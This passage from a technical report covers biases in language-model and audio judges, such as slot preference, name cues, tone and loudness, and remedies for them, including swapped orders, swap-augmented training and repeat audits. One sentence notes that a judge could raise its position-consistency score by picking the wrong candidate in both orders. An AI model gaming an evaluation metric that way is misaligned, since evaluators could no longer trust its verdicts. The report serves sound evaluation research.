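The most dependable remedy is to remove the cue from the prompt. Telling the judge to ignore it is a poor substitute, as Lukassen and colleagues show. Their prompt told every judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. Eight of the judges were typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of generating text. All eight still changed verdicts when the answers swapped places, and several favored an answer attributed to a famous model. Deleting names, dates and earlier scores avoids the second problem, although a judge may still recognise a model from its style.

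A blueprint judge can lose most of its accuracy when a specialist label is deleted, as happened on emotion in the July 2026 audit. In that case, the developer should report the classifier's answer directly and use the judge for questions the classifier can't answer.

Warnings are easy to add, but the evidence that they work is mixed. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to disregard length barely changed its preference for fuller sentences, and warning agent judges about unreliable reviewers also made them ignore correct reviews. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) proposes two stronger versions and tests them on Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4. One warns the judge about the specific bias under test. The other has the judge examine its first verdict for bias and then decide again. The study measures position bias by whether the verdict stays the same when the candidates are swapped, so a judge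 could improve its score by choosing the wrong candidate in both orders. Asking a model to reconsider can also introduce errors. In Hu and Qu's conformity experiment, a plain request to double-check made small models abandon 10% of their correct answers. An evaluator who adds a review step should therefore also run it on items without a cue.

Instructions can help a judge that has the ability but doesn't use it. When Miller and colleagues told judges to pay attention to tone, the score of Amazon's Nova 2 Pro rose from 48.8% to 59.8% with one recording, while GPT-4o's stayed at about 54%. They suggest that a judge this sensitive to wording may be usable in a pipeline that always includes the instruction, but not as a general-purpose evaluator.

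To control for cues in the sound, Huo and colleagues recommend setting all clips to the same loudness and trimming silence at both ends, unless those properties are part of the criterion. This doesn't remove the judge's preference, which will still affect any unprocessed clip. Such processing also doesn't address the preference for richer wording, but a developer comparing text-to-speech systems can avoid that problem by having every system read the same text.

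### Averaging over orders

Running both orders and averaging the results cancels a slot's advantage. A candidate gets one point if the judge picks it twice, half a point if the judge locks onto a slot, and none if the judge rejects it twice, so each locked pair becomes a tie. Audio-Flamingo-3's 60 naturalness pairs become about 52 ties, 6 right choices and 2 wrong ones. The 120 runs therefore produce 8 preferences, and the ties give no information about which clip was better.

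Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, objected that running both orders and declaring a tie in such cases doubles the number of judge calls without making the judge more reliable. They were right about individual verdicts, but when the aim is to rank systems, the procedure at least prevents a system from gaining by its slot. Running each pair once in a random order gives the same expected win rates with half the calls, but the evaluator can't tell on which pairs the judge would have locked onto one slot.

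A tie produced this way is also ambiguous, since it can occur because A and B are close in quality or because the judge has a strong slot preference. BayesJudge, the method of Zhang and colleagues, accounts for this by estimating each judge's slot preference from many swapped pairs and combining the judge's verdicts with human labels. It returns probabilities for A, B and a tie, so an evaluator can send the uncertain pairs to a person. It uses the verdicts better than a fixed rule does, but it can't recover a preference that the verdicts don't show.

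### Training judges on swapped pairs

Zhu and colleagues tried to correct slot preference during training. They fine-tuned open models to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts and added copies of the training pairs with the answers and scores swapped, which they call swap augmentation. The table gives results in percent for their 7-billion-parameter model. All rows except the last use 3,500 training examples.

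| Version | Agreement with GPT-4 | Same verdict in both orders | Shifted toward first slot | Shifted toward second slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.87 | 73.45 | 19.83 | 6.72 |
| Swapped copies added | 76.51 | 78.89 | 15.34 | 5.77 |
| Explanation before score | 75.54 | 74.39 | 15.05 | 10.56 |
| 100,000 examples, no swapped copies | 83.71 | 82.62 | 12.31 | 5.07 |

Swapped copies raised consistency by 5.4 points but agreement by only 0.6. Of the remaining inconsistency, 73% favored the first slot, compared with 75% at baseline. The method also limits agreement, because if GPT-4 chose an answer for its position, the swapped copy teaches the new judge to prefer that answer in both orders. Asking for the explanation first spread the errors more evenly between the slots but barely reduced them. More training data helped more than either change.

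Fine-tuning a judge on one prompt format can also make it worse on another. The baseline model was trained without reference answers, and its consistency fell from 73.45% to 67.75% when the prompt included one. Training on a mix of examples with and without references raised consistency on prompts with a reference to 81.24%, so the training data should include the format in which the judge will be used.

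Fine-tuning doesn't always remove shortcuts, even in the more recent speech judges. SpeechJudge-GRM, trained on human preferences between clips, still strongly favored the second clip in a test of richer wording by Huo and colleagues. They propose training judges on explanations that point to a specific word, pause or change of volume, but they haven't tested whether this removes the shortcuts.

### Changing the format or the judge

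A new input format can replace one failure with another. Separate files reduced GPT-Audio's lock when comparing clean and noisy clips, but most of the preferences this revealed were for the noisy clip. The developer should rerun the positive controls after changing the format and check q as well as L.

Replacing the judge helps if the new one passes the probe for the attribute in question. An October 2026 audit by Lukassen and colleagues included five language models from that year, among them GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These five hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. They improve on the early judges in this respect, but each pair contained a preferred and a rejected answer, and pairs closer in quality could still expose a preference for one position.

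Each of the typed decision models was biased in three to eight of the twelve tests. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. These models cost 37 times less and changed fewer verdicts when the same prompt ran twice, but a developer who chose one for those reasons could bring back biases that the newer language models had largely overcome.

The evidence on audio judges is older. The newest judge in Huo and colleagues' September 2026 audit is Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February. A search in early October 2026 found no shortcut audit of audio judges released since the summer. The text results can't substitute for such an audit, because a model that ignores the order of two written answers may still lock onto one position when it compares two voices.

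### When to repeat an audit

A developer should repeat the relevant probes after any change to the model version, the prompt, the input format or the classifier that supplies labels. Even a familiar base model needs a new audit when its way of answering changes. For example, Perplexity Decider, one of the typed decision models, is the language model Qwen3.8-27B with a different output stage. The developer should also repeat the probes when the judge is given new kinds of material, such as when a judge tested on acted English speech starts to rate phone calls in Thai.

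The judge can also become less useful without changing, because successive versions of a voice system get closer in quality as the developer improves it, and slot preference then determines more of the comparisons. A lock rate measured on clearly different clips will then be too optimistic, so the developer should track the rate on current pairs as well as on the fixed controls.

A small control set can serve as a routine check between full audits. Suppose a judge normally locks on almost none of 30 easy pairs, and the developer investigates whenever it locks on four or more. If the true lock rate rises to 20%, the check will detect the change 88% of the time. If the rate rises only to 10%, the check will detect it 35% of the time, so detecting smaller changes requires a larger set or several rounds with new pairs.
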